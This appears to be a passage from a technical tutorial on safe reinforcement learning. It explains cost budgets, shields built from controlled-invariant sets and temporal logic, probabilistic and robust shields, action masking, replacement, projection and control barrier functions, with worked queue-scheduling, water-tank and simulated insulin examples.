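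Finding the right weight is also hard because, as Ramirez and colleagues note, a weight has no meaning on its own. It converts between quantities such as jobs finished and degrees of overheating, so a weight that works for one task may fail on another. When there are several requirements, designers must tune all the weights together, because raising one changes how much the others matter.

Despite these problems, penalties are reasonable for preferences. For example, an operator may want related jobs to run near each other but accept a slower network when machines are scarce. The operator can choose a penalty weight that reflects this trade-off. A penalty is a poor choice when no gain elsewhere would persuade the operator to accept a violation.

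### Turning a budget into a rule for each step

Some requirements limit a total within every run, such as "move at most 20 running jobs between machines per day". This is a hard constraint on a sum, so a policy that makes 10 moves on half of all days and 30 on the others would break it, even though it averages 20. Checking the total at the end of the day would be too late, so the system has to track the remaining budget and check each action against it.

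Let $B$ be the budget, $b_t$ the amount left before step $t$, and $c(s_t, a_t)$ the cost of the action:

$$b_0 = B, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - c(s_t, a_t)$$

The safety layer allows an action $a$ only if $c(s_t, a) \le b_t$. The proof that no run can exceed the budget takes two lines:

1. The budget starts at $b_0 = B \ge 0$, and an allowed action costs at most $b_t$, so $b_{t+1} \ge 0$ at every step.
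2. Since $b_t$ equals $B$ minus everything spent so far, the amount spent never exceeds $B$.

Wachi and colleagues prove that the per-step rule is equivalent to the limit on total cost when costs are never negative. The rule therefore never blocks an action in a run that stays within the budget. The proof requires no model of the system and no assumption about the policy.

The rule works only if there is always an action that uses none of the budget, such as leaving every job where it is. The layer must also be able to calculate how much of the budget an action will use before the policy takes it. It can count job moves in advance, but it can't predict how many log entries a scheduling decision will cause the machine to drop.

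The policy's state should include the remaining budget. A scheduler with one move left should probably save it for an emergency, while one with ten left can use a move to shorten a queue. Without that number, the state is the same in both situations, and the process is no longer Markov, because the actions the layer allows depend on how much of the budget has been used. If the budget renews at a fixed time, the state should also include the time left until then.

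The rule lets a policy spend the whole budget in the first hour. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) addresses this by dividing the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and blocking any action that costs more than this share. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the share starts at 0.1 and doubles to 0.2 if the policy spends nothing in the first half. Equal shares suit small costs, but they would block job moves, which cost 1 each, until the last ten steps.

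Tomashevskiy tested a version that also tightens the threshold in dense or rapidly changing traffic. On four simulated driving tasks, this version reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. Some collisions remained because the layer limits an estimated cost based on the distance to other vehicles, which does not rule out collisions.

### A penalty and a budget compared

In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues compared a budget with a penalty on a simulated insulin-dosing task. Every five minutes for 24 hours, the policy could give a virtual patient fast-acting insulin, long-acting insulin or nothing, to keep the patient's glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

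One agent had a hard budget of 40 interventions, of which at most 12 could be fast-acting, and could see how much of the budget remained. For the other agent, Mguni and colleagues removed the budget and the information about it, and used a penalty with a weight of 0.1 instead. In both versions, a safety layer also blocked doses that it predicted would push glucose too low. The paper counts these overrides separately from those that enforced the budget.

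| | Hard budget | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per day | 40 | 82.6 |
| Long-acting / fast-acting | 40 / 0 | 52.8 / 29.8 |
| Time in range | 91.04% | 96.67% |
| Time below range | 0% | 0% |

The agent with the penalty controlled glucose better, by about 81 minutes a day, but used more than twice as many interventions. If the budget of 40 is a real limit, the better control is irrelevant because the patient could not have had the extra doses. If 40 is only a preference, the budget may be too strict. Which is true depends on why someone chose 40, and that can't be determined from the experiment.

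The comparison also uses one training seed and one virtual patient, evaluated over five simulated days. The hard-budget agent did about as well on four further seeds, but Mguni and colleagues trained the penalty agent only once, with one penalty weight. A larger weight might have brought its average down to 40, but would not have guaranteed 40 on any particular day. The penalty agent also received no information about a remaining budget, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the missing information.

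Mguni and colleagues also tried Lagrangian training on this task, with the hard budget still in place. The resulting agent kept glucose in range only 11% of the time, mostly because it gave too little insulin. This is weak evidence against the method, because the same learning algorithm without the Lagrangian penalty reached only 13%. Both versions made far fewer training updates than the more successful agents.

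A third agent shows why it is important to define what a budget counts. It chose both kinds of insulin together and averaged 43.4 interventions under the same budget of 40, without a recorded violation. The table counts each kind separately, while the budget uses the simulator's own cost measure, and the agent sometimes gave both kinds in one step. The penalty agent would have exceeded 40 on either count, since it gave long-acting insulin on 52.8 steps a day. Staying within a budget does not show that an agent uses its doses well. The third agent kept glucose in range only 61% of the time, and on one test day it waited more than six hours before its first dose while glucose rose to 255.

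### Sorting the constraints of a scheduler

Most schedulers have several of these kinds of requirements. The table lists the usual form of each and the information a safety layer needs to enforce it.

| Requirement | Form | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: the memory that jobs reserve fits on the machine | Hard constraint | Reservations |
| Capacity with overbooking: the memory that jobs actually use fits | Chance constraint or expected total | A forecast of use |
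| Precedence: a job starts only after the jobs it depends on finish | Hard constraint | Which jobs have finished |
| Placement: a job runs only on permitted machines | Hard constraint | Machine types and locations |
| Maximum waiting time for every job | Hard constraint, if the operator can refuse jobs | Job lengths and future arrivals |
| Maximum waiting time for 99% of jobs | Limit on an average | Waiting times so far and a forecast |
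| At most 20 job moves per day | Hard budget | Moves so far |

Precedence and placement constraints are the easiest to enforce, because the layer can check whether an action is allowed using only the current state. An action mask is enough for both.

A capacity limit is just as easy to enforce if it applies to reservations, but many operators overbook because jobs rarely use everything they reserve. Suppose 14 jobs each reserve 10 gigabytes and usually use 6, on a machine with 100. They usually use 84 gigabytes in total, but would need 140 if they all used their full reservations at once. An operator who accepts all 14 no longer has a hard constraint and is relying on their peaks rarely coinciding. A chance constraint represents this risk accurately because it limits the probability that total use exceeds capacity.

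A maximum waiting time often can't be enforced as a hard constraint because no policy can meet it. If four five-minute jobs arrive together at a machine that runs one job at a time, the last must wait 15 minutes. A ten-minute limit is then impossible unless the operator refuses a job or adds a machine. Operators therefore often promise a maximum wait for only 99% of jobs. This limits an average, the fraction of jobs that wait too long, so the remaining 1% can wait for hours.

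Even when there is enough capacity, checking whether any job has already waited too long does not guarantee a limit on waiting time. Suppose the limit is ten minutes, the machine is idle, and the policy proposes an uninterruptible 30-minute job. No other job is waiting, so the check passes. If another job arrives a minute later, it must wait 29 minutes, and no later decision can prevent the violation. To guarantee the limit, the layer would have to reject the long job before any other job arrives.

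## Safe states, and how a shield is computed

A layer that checks only the next state can allow an action that causes harm later, such as starting the 30-minute job that makes a later arrival wait too long. The layer must also check whether the requirement can still be met from that next state. Most of the work in computing a shield is finding the states from which it can.

### One server and three queues

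A server handles three queues, A, B and C, and serves one of them in each time slot. Each queue has a counter that tracks the number of slots since it was last served. Serving a queue resets its counter to 0 and raises the other two by 1. The hard constraint is that no counter may exceed 3. The policy always proposes A.

With the counters written in the order A, B, C, the system starts at (0, 0, 0), and two turns for A lead to (0, 2, 2). A third turn for A leads to (0, 3, 3). That state breaks no limit, so a check of the next state lets the action through. In the slot after that, every choice fails:

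| Queue served in (0, 3, 3) | Next state | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 4, 4) | B and C |
| B | (1, 0, 4) | C |
| C | (1, 4, 0) | B |

A correct shield must therefore act one slot earlier, in (0, 2, 2), and serve B or C instead of A. Serving B changes the counters to (1, 0, 3). The shield must then serve C, which changes them to (2, 1, 0). The policy can then serve A for two slots before the shield overrides it again, so the override rate settles at one half.

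### Deriving the safe states

A queue with counter $w$ can wait at most $3-w$ more slots, so it needs a turn within the next $4-w$. A queue at 3 needs the very next slot, a queue at 2 needs one of the next two, and so on. Since the server gives only $k$ turns in $k$ slots, a state is hopeless unless it meets this condition:

> For every $k$ from 1 up, at most $k$ queues need a turn within the next $k$ slots.

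With three queues, the condition reduces to two tests. At most one counter may equal 3 (the case $k=1$), and at most two counters may be 2 or more ($k=2$). For larger $k$ the condition always holds, because there are only three queues. The state (0, 2, 2) passes both tests, (0, 3, 3) fails the first, and (2, 2, 2) fails the second.

The condition is also sufficient, because serving the longest-waiting queue keeps it true:

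1. Only a queue at 3 could exceed the limit in this slot. There is at most one such queue, and it is the longest-waiting one, so it gets the turn.
2. Take $k=1$ or $k=2$. A queue that needs a turn within $k$ slots after this one needed a turn within $k+1$ slots before it, and there were at most $k+1$ such queues. If there were any, the longest-waiting queue was among them. It has now had its turn, so its counter is 0 and it can wait three more slots. It no longer needs a turn within $k$ slots, so at most $k$ such queues remain.
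3. The new state therefore passes both tests, and the same argument applies to the next slot, and to every slot after that.

The shield can let the policy serve any queue as long as the resulting state passes the tests, instead of imposing this rule. In (0, 1, 1), for example, all three choices are acceptable.

The same proof works for $n$ queues and a limit of $L$, provided that $n \le L+1$. It also shows how far ahead a shield may need to look. Suppose that 20 queues start at 0, the limit is 24, and the policy serves only A. After six slots, the other 19 queues must all be served within the next 19 slots, which is just possible. After the seventh, they must all be served within the next 18, so a violation is certain, even though every counter is at 7 or below and the violation can be delayed until the 18th of those slots.

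Checking only the next state is not enough here because counters can be tied. Once every queue has had a turn, no two counters are equal, so the check would be enough in this simple system. In a real scheduler, jobs that arrive together keep creating new ties.

Serving the longest-waiting queue is a special case of earliest deadline first, a classic scheduling rule that runs whichever job is due soonest. *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that, on one processor with interruptible jobs, this rule meets every deadline whenever any schedule can.

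### The largest safe set

The queue example has 64 states in which every counter is between 0 and 3. These form the admissible set, the states that currently break no limit. The set includes (0, 3, 3), so staying admissible for one more slot is not enough to ensure safety.

A controlled-invariant set $S$ is a set of admissible states in which some action always keeps the system inside. If $\text{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$, the definition is

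$$\text{for every } s \in S \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq S$$

If the system starts in $S$ and the shield permits only actions that keep it there, the constraint holds forever, whatever the policy proposes.

A system can have many such sets. In the queue example, the states (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) form one, since serving the queue at 2 leads from each state to the next. A shield built on those three states would be correct but extremely conservative, because it would force a fixed rotation and leave the policy no choice of action.

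Designers therefore want the largest controlled-invariant set. There is only one, because merging two controlled-invariant sets gives another: each state can keep using the action that worked in its original set. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute it as follows:

1. Start with the admissible set.
2. Delete every state in which each available action can lead outside the remaining set.
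3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.

The procedure never deletes a state from a controlled-invariant set, because as long as the whole set remains, each of its states has an action that stays inside. When the procedure stops, every remaining state also has such an action, so what remains is itself controlled-invariant. On the queue example it takes two rounds:

| Round | States deleted | Number | Remaining |
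|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 64 |
| 1 | Two or three counters at 3 | 10 | 54 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 2), and (3, 2, 2) in any order | 4 | 50 |
| 3 | None | 0 | 50 |

The 50 remaining states are exactly those that pass the two tests. The shield can store them in a table and permit an action only if every state that can follow it is in the table.

If the procedure deletes the starting state, no shield can guarantee the requirement. With a limit of 1 instead of 3, for example, the procedure would delete every state, since one server can't give each of three queues a turn in every two slots. The designer would then have to relax the limit or add a server.

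### An environment that plays against the shield

In the queue example, each action has exactly one result, but most systems are less predictable. Wind may push a drone into the next cell of its map, and other people's jobs may arrive at any time. The usual way to get an absolute guarantee is to treat the situation as a two-player game, in which the controller picks an action and the environment then picks any next state the model allows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls a state safe if the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. Game theorists call the set of these states the winning region. The deletion procedure already finds this region, because it rejects an action if even one possible next state is outside the remaining set.

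Suppose the server can stall for a slot, so no queue gets a turn and all three counters rise. If the model lets the environment stall the server at any time, four stalls in a row break the limit from any state, so the procedure deletes all 64 states.

A designer may know that the server never stalls more than once in any four consecutive slots. The model can include this if its state also records the time since the last stall. A fixed rotation is then enough to stay within the limit. From (0, 1, 2), a stall leads to (1, 2, 3), and turns for C, B and A, in that order, restore (0, 1, 2) before another stall is possible. The guarantee now depends on the assumption about stalls as well as on the calculation.

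This approach requires only a list of possible events, not their probabilities, so it suits systems with little data. Its drawback is that it gives a very rare event as much weight as a common one.

A program can solve the game by working backwards from the violations and following each transition once, so the time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of queues. With $n$ queues and a limit of $L$, there are $(L+1)^n$ admissible states, or about $9 \times 10^{27}$ for 20 queues and a limit of 24. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need almost 300 billion years, whereas the counting condition gives the same answer by sorting 20 numbers.

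Few systems have such a convenient formula, so engineers shrink the model instead. Goodall and colleagues describe safety abstractions, which leave out everything that does not affect the requirement. In their version of Pac-Man, the player must avoid a ghost while collecting coins, but the coins don't affect where the ghost can go. If there were 20 coins, each either present or collected, ignoring them would make the model about a million times smaller. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, such reductions let current methods handle billions of states, though real applications may require far more. For continuous systems such as vehicles, engineers often describe the safe set with a formula instead of a list, as with barrier functions.

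Scheduling theory can also replace part of the computation. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues model a processor as a game between a scheduler and a task generator. Some deadlines are hard, meaning the scheduler must never miss them, while missing any of the others incurs a penalty. A search program looks for schedules with low penalties but can make only safe choices, which are found either by solving the game or by applying the earliest-deadline-first rule. This worked on systems with more than $10^{20}$ states, far too many for the standard tools that analyse the whole model. They also tried a deep Q-network with very high penalties for missing a hard deadline, and it remained unsafe even after long training.

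### From a logical formula to a shield

Many requirements concern the order or timing of events, which a list of forbidden states cannot express directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) handles such requirements for learned policies by starting from a formula in linear temporal logic. This logic adds operators to "and", "or" and "not", mainly $\mathbf{G}$ ("always"), $\mathbf{X}$ ("at the next step"), $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually") and $\mathbf{U}$ ("until").

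Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. For closing, the formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big)$$

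In words, whenever the valve is open now and closed a second later, it also stays closed for the two seconds after that.

The shield follows from the formula in four steps:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads what happens. This one keeps track of how recently the valve moved and enters an error state if anything breaks the formula.
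2. The designer supplies a second automaton that describes how the water level can change.
3. The program combines the two, so that each state of the game consists of one state from each automaton. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
4. The program solves the game, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to stay in the winning region.

The first automaton keeps track of past events. This is needed because whether the valve may close now depends on when it opened, which can't be determined from the water level. In a scheduler's state, the remaining budget of job moves serves the same purpose.

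The resulting shield enforces two limits that aren't in the specification. It doesn't let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second would add 6 litres, so 93 is the highest whole number from which the tank is certain to stay below 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could flow out before the valve may open again.

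Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. A vague model therefore makes a shield conservative. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.2 litres per second, for example, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, but the shield still blocks it because the model allows faster inflow.

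A shield is useless if its model is wrong. If the tank fills faster than 2 litres per second, for example, the observed behaviour no longer matches the second automaton. The construction counts all such states as won, since no one can expect the shield to work in an environment that the designer ruled out. The simplified game can never leave these states, so the shield stops blocking actions. Engineers can at least use the mismatch as an alarm, since it proves that the model is wrong.

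### Allowing a small risk

Where an absolute guarantee is impossible, a shield can limit the probability of a violation instead. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines an action as safe if, after it, the lowest achievable probability of a violation within $h$ steps is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. With $\beta_h(s)$ for the lowest achievable probability from state $s$, the calculation starts from $\beta_0(s) = 0$ for every state without a violation and works up one step at a time:

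$$\beta_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\beta_{h-1}(s')$$

States with a violation always have value 1. The computation time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon $h$.

Suppose the server stalls at random in 1% of slots. The table shows the risk of a violation over two slots, starting from (0, 2, 1) and assuming the best choice in the second slot.

| First action | Risk within two slots |
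|---|---|
| Serve A | 1% |
| Serve B | 0.01% |
| Serve C | 1% |

After a turn for A or C, B's counter is at 3, so a single stall in the second slot breaks the limit. After a turn for B, it takes two stalls in a row to break the limit. A shield with a threshold of 0.1% permits only B, although all three actions would be safe if the server never stalled.

The horizon has to be finite. With random stalls, four in a row will eventually happen, so over an unlimited time every state has a risk of 100% and the shield would permit no actions. Designers can set the horizon to the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

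The threshold affects what a policy can do. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a simulation in which a drone delivered packages among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it off course. With a threshold of zero over 20 steps, the drone had to fly around the buildings. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it could fly between them, though a little further from the walls than a drone without a shield.

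This kind of shield has a serious weakness because it evaluates each action separately. Suppose an action carries a 6% risk of a crash and the limit for a four-step run is 10%. Taking the action once is acceptable, as long as the policy behaves safely afterwards. But if there is no crash, the shield makes the same calculation at the next step and permits the action again. A policy that takes the action at all four steps crashes in 22% of runs.

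Alternatively, a shield can track how much risk the policy has already taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* favors shields that don't, because those that do tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict a policy because of dangers it has already escaped. That preference is reasonable if $\varepsilon$ is a rough setting for caution, but if the limit applies to the whole run, the shield has to track past risk.

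Goodall and colleagues describe a method that does this. The state includes a remaining risk budget $b$, which starts at the permitted risk for the whole run. When the policy chooses an action, it also divides the budget among the states that might come next, giving each a new budget $b(s')$ that is at least the lowest achievable risk from there. The shield requires that

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,b(s') \le b$$

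The budget can rise or fall, but its average never rises. A state with a violation has a risk of 1, so its budget must also be 1. The probability of reaching such a state therefore can't exceed the starting budget.

The policy can divide its risk budget among the possible next states in whichever way earns the most reward. Suppose the permitted risk is 0.5 and an action leads to one state with probability 0.1 and to another with probability 0.9. The policy can accept a failure probability of 1 in the rare state, which uses only 0.1 of the permitted 0.5, or it can take no risk there and accept a risk of up to $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56, in the common one.

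### Shields from uncertain probabilities

All of these calculations assume the designer knows the probabilities, but in practice someone has to estimate them from data. An estimate that is slightly too low can make the shield permit an action it should block.

A server that stalls in 1% of slots has a 37% chance of going 100 slots without a stall. An engineer who watches those 100 slots would naturally estimate the stall rate as zero, and a shield based on that estimate would let the policy serve any queue in (0, 2, 1).

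Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield then assumes that an adversary picks the worst values within the intervals:

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s')$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals, and $\beta$ is again 1 in states with a violation. To limit the risk over a whole run, the shield uses a budget like the one above but calculates the average with the adversary's probabilities.

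For the server, the standard 95% interval for the stall rate after 100 slots without a stall runs from 0 to 3.6%. At the upper end, serving A or C in (0, 2, 1) has a two-slot risk of 3.6%, and serving B has a risk of 0.13%. All three exceed the threshold of 0.1%, so no action is permitted and no shield exists. After 10,000 slots with 100 stalls, the upper end is about 1.2%. The risk for B is then at most 0.015%, so the shield permits B and blocks A and C, as it would with the true rate.

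Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys their shield stays within the permitted risk on the true system, provided that the intervals contain the true probabilities. The guarantee therefore involves two probabilities: the chance that the data produced intervals that miss the true values, and the permitted risk of a violation if the intervals are correct. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the best policy the shield allows comes close to the best safe policy, and gets closer as the data grow.

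All the intervals have to be right at once, which takes more data in a larger model. For 95% confidence in 1,000 transition probabilities together, the simple method sets each interval at 99.995% confidence. An event that has never appeared in the data may still be possible, so the designer must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for any that are.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on six small tasks, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from single estimates often earned high rewards, but they frequently missed the required level of safety when they had few or a moderate number of samples. The robust shields met that level whenever the program could build one, but it could not do so with few samples in one version of Pac-Man. The robust shields earned lower rewards with few samples, and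 their rewards approached those of a shield with the true probabilities as the data grew. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to measure small risks accurately, so the proofs are stronger evidence for the robust shields than the experiments are.

The samples came from a simulator, where a program can safely try dangerous actions any number of times. The intervals cover the error from having too few samples, but not the difference between the simulator and the real system. On real equipment, collecting the data could itself cause violations. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues studied this problem in scheduling and found that a scheduler cannot always learn without missing a hard deadline, though they give conditions under which it can. Because they assume that the tasks are independent, they could also reduce the data needed by learning how often each task arrives and how long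 it runs, instead of estimating a separate probability for every transition of the whole system.

### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

A shield that blocks individual actions can enforce "B gets a turn within four slots" but not "B eventually gets a turn", because only violations of the first can be detected after finitely many slots. Goodall and colleagues define a safety property as a requirement for which every violation has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Four slots without a turn for B are a bad prefix for the first requirement. The second has no bad prefix, because even after a million slots of serving only A, the server could still serve B in the next one. Requirements of this second type, that something good eventually happens, are called liveness properties.

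A shield blocks an action when the action would make the requirement impossible to meet. Serving A never makes it impossible to serve B later, so the shield never blocks it, and the policy can serve A forever. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) reduces the problem to two states, 0 and 1. Each action picks the next state, and the requirement is to reach state 1 eventually. State 1 is always one step away, so the shield allows every action, even if the policy always picks 0.

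The shield could force a turn for B at some point, but choosing that point would mean setting a deadline. No choice is clearly right, because however long the shield waits, the policy might have served B in the next slot on its own.

With a deadline of $D$ slots, the requirement becomes a safety property. To track the deadline, So and colleagues add a timer to the state that counts down at every step, which makes running out of time before reaching the goal an ordinary violation. The deletion procedure then works as before. The three queue counters are timers of this kind that count up instead of down. The rule "no counter may exceed 3" means that each queue gets a turn in every four consecutive slots.

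If the designer sets $D$ too low, there may be no safe states, as with three queues and a limit of 1. A larger $D$ gives the policy more freedom but permits longer delays. It also enlarges the model, because each timer can multiply the number of states by up to $D+1$.

The methods for enforcing "eventually" without a deadline depend on randomness. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, blocking dead ends, such as a drone draining its battery before it arrives, can be enough if the policy sometimes picks permitted actions at random. Designers usually switch off this random exploration after training.

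*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that itself steers the policy towards its goal. It works with policies that choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. The shield raises the probability of actions that make progress towards the goal, and an operator can change how strongly it does so while the system runs. For example, a robot might wander freely when its battery is full and be steered strongly towards the charger when it is low. The method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

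This kind of push makes the good event certain in the long run but doesn't limit how long it takes. If B has a 5% chance of a turn in each slot, it waits 20 slots on average, but about one wait in 170 lasts more than 100 slots. An operator who can't accept such long waits has to set a deadline.

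## Changing a single action: masking, replacement and projection

A designer who has computed the safe states can test any proposed action, but must also decide what happens when an action fails the test. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the options into three methods. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement swaps an unsafe choice for some safe action, and projection swaps it for the nearest safe action. If the test is correct and the system starts in a safe state, all three give the same guarantee. They differ in what the safety layer has to compute and in how much of the policy's preference they preserve.

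### Masking

A policy network for discrete actions gives each action a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a policy gives three queues scores of 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and a requirement forbids the first queue. The mask replaces the first score with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The first probability becomes effectively zero, and the other two rise to 0.731 and 0.269. The second queue is still 2.7 times as likely as the third, so the mask preserves the policy's relative preferences among the permitted actions.

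Networks that estimate values, like the one in Aegis, need a slightly different mask. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) sets the value of every infeasible action to minus infinity, so the action with the highest value is always feasible. Random exploration also draws only from feasible actions. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the training target must use the mask too. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next state has a forbidden action with an estimated value of 10 and a permitted one with a value of 4. The correct target is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. Without the mask, the target would be 10, and training would steer the policy towards states that seem valuable because of an action it can never take.

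Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the policy gradient remains valid when a mask changes the network's output. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the expected return fastest. Training estimates it by multiplying the derivative of the log-probability of each chosen action by the return that followed. This works if the probabilities are differentiable functions of the parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the network and mask together form a policy whose gradient can be estimated in the usual way.

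The proof requires training to use the same probabilities the policy used to choose the action. Suppose the policy picks the second queue and receives a return of 1. Each row shows how the resulting update changes the three scores.

| Probabilities used in the update | First (forbidden) | Second (chosen) | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0 | +0.269 | −0.269 |
| Unmasked | −0.665 | +0.755 | −0.090 |

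The programming mistake in the second row is easy to make because the program still chooses only permitted actions. Huang and Ontañón measured its effect in a small strategy game where the policy directed a worker to collect resources. On the largest map, the mistaken version needed 49% of the training steps to solve the task, while the correct one needed 18%.

The same experiment compared masking with penalizing the policy for selecting a map position that held no usable unit. Usually only two positions held one, so a random selection was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.3% on the largest. One penalty setting reached the full return of 40 on the smallest map, but none averaged more than 1 on the three larger maps, while masking reached 40 on all three. The mask has to stay in place after training, though, because returns fell to about 17 on the two largest maps when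 it was removed.

Factory scheduling suits masks because few actions are valid at any moment. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) trained schedulers for simulated workshops where jobs arrive at random and machines break down. They derived the mask from a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between "places" when "transitions" fire. A transition can fire only if each of its input places holds a token. For example, the transition "start milling" might need one token for a part that has been drilled and another for an idle mill. Tokens can also carry attributes such as a job type, which a guard function on each transition checks. The policy's actions are the transitions, so the Petri net that simulates the workshop also supplies the mask.

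Lassoued and colleagues report that their schedulers consistently beat conventional dispatching rules. They also tried a second kind of mask, which lowers the scores of invalid actions during training so that the network itself learns the guard functions. The network then depends less on an external mask, but it only approximates the guard functions. An invalid action left with a small probability will eventually occur, so a hard constraint still needs the ordinary mask.

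Masking requires the layer to test every action in every state, not just the proposed one. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of actions, and the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 in total. When there are this many, designers often divide each action into parts and mask each part separately, but this can allow bad combinations. For example, if a cluster scheduler places two 60-gigabyte jobs at once, a machine with 100 gigabytes free passes the test for each job but can't hold both. The scheduler can avoid this problem by placing the jobs one at a time and updating the mask in between.

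A mask can also forbid every action. If all the scores become −100,000,000, the softmax gives every action the same probability, and the program picks a forbidden one at random without reporting an error. The designer therefore needs either a proof that some action is always permitted or a default for when none is.

### Replacement

Replacement needs less information than masking because it requires only a safety test for the proposed action and one safe action to substitute for it. If a fallback controller supplies that action, the amount of computation does not grow with the number of actions. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that this is the only feasible option when the layer has too little time to compute the whole set of safe actions.

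The substitute can also be a random safe action or the result of a search. In the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, the policy can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Shao and colleagues that samples new actions near the rejected one and executes the closest that passes the safety check, or a fallback if none does.

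With the three queues from above, the choice of substitute makes a large difference to what the system does:

| Method | First queue | Second queue | Third queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Random safe action | 0 | 0.577 | 0.423 |
| Policy's next-ranked action | 0 | 0.910 | 0.090 |
| Fallback that always picks the third queue | 0 | 0.245 | 0.755 |

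Every method with a layer satisfies the requirement equally well, but the fallback reverses the policy's preference between the two permitted queues, and random replacement mostly erases it. Here the policy proposes the forbidden queue two-thirds of the time, so the replacement rule chooses the action more often than the policy does. Rejections would make little difference if they happened only once an hour.

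In continuous control, replacement can also cause abrupt changes. A car that switches between a learned policy and full braking several times a second is uncomfortable and may be hard on its brakes. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blend the two actions instead:

$$\tilde{a} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the estimated risk grows, so the safe controller takes over gradually. The random variance in the policy's action shrinks at the same time, falling to a quarter of its original value at $\lambda = 0.5$.

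Blending weakens the guarantee. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two steering commands leads into it. Cao and colleagues choose $\lambda$ to keep the probability of failing the safety test below a tolerance, using an approximation of how the safety margin changes between the two actions. This is a chance constraint, so unsafe actions can still occur and a separate hard check has to catch them. They tested the method in simulation and on a real cart that balances a pole.

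### Projection and barrier functions

Projection replaces a proposed numerical action with the closest action in $K(x)$, the set of safe actions, as the last layer of Yun and colleagues' network does. This requires a distance between actions, which is obvious for cooling rates but has no natural definition for queues. When an action combines different quantities, such as a fan speed and a valve angle, the designer also has to decide how to weight differences in one against differences in the other.

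The usual way to define $K(x)$ starts with a safety margin $h(x)$, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. For a room that must not exceed 27 degrees, the margin at temperature $T$ is $h = 27 - T$. A filter could simply require the next margin to be at least zero. Control engineers often use a stricter rule, under which one step may use up at most a fraction $a$ of the current margin, with $0 < a \le 1$:

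$$h(x_{k}) - h(x_{k+1}) \le a\,h(x_k)$$

Rearranging gives the discrete-time barrier condition:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-a)\,h(x_k)$$

Applying the condition $k$ times gives $h(x_k) \ge (1-a)^k h(x_0)$, so a margin that starts at zero or above never becomes negative. $h$ is a control barrier function if every safe state has an available action that satisfies the condition. The safe states then form a controlled-invariant set.

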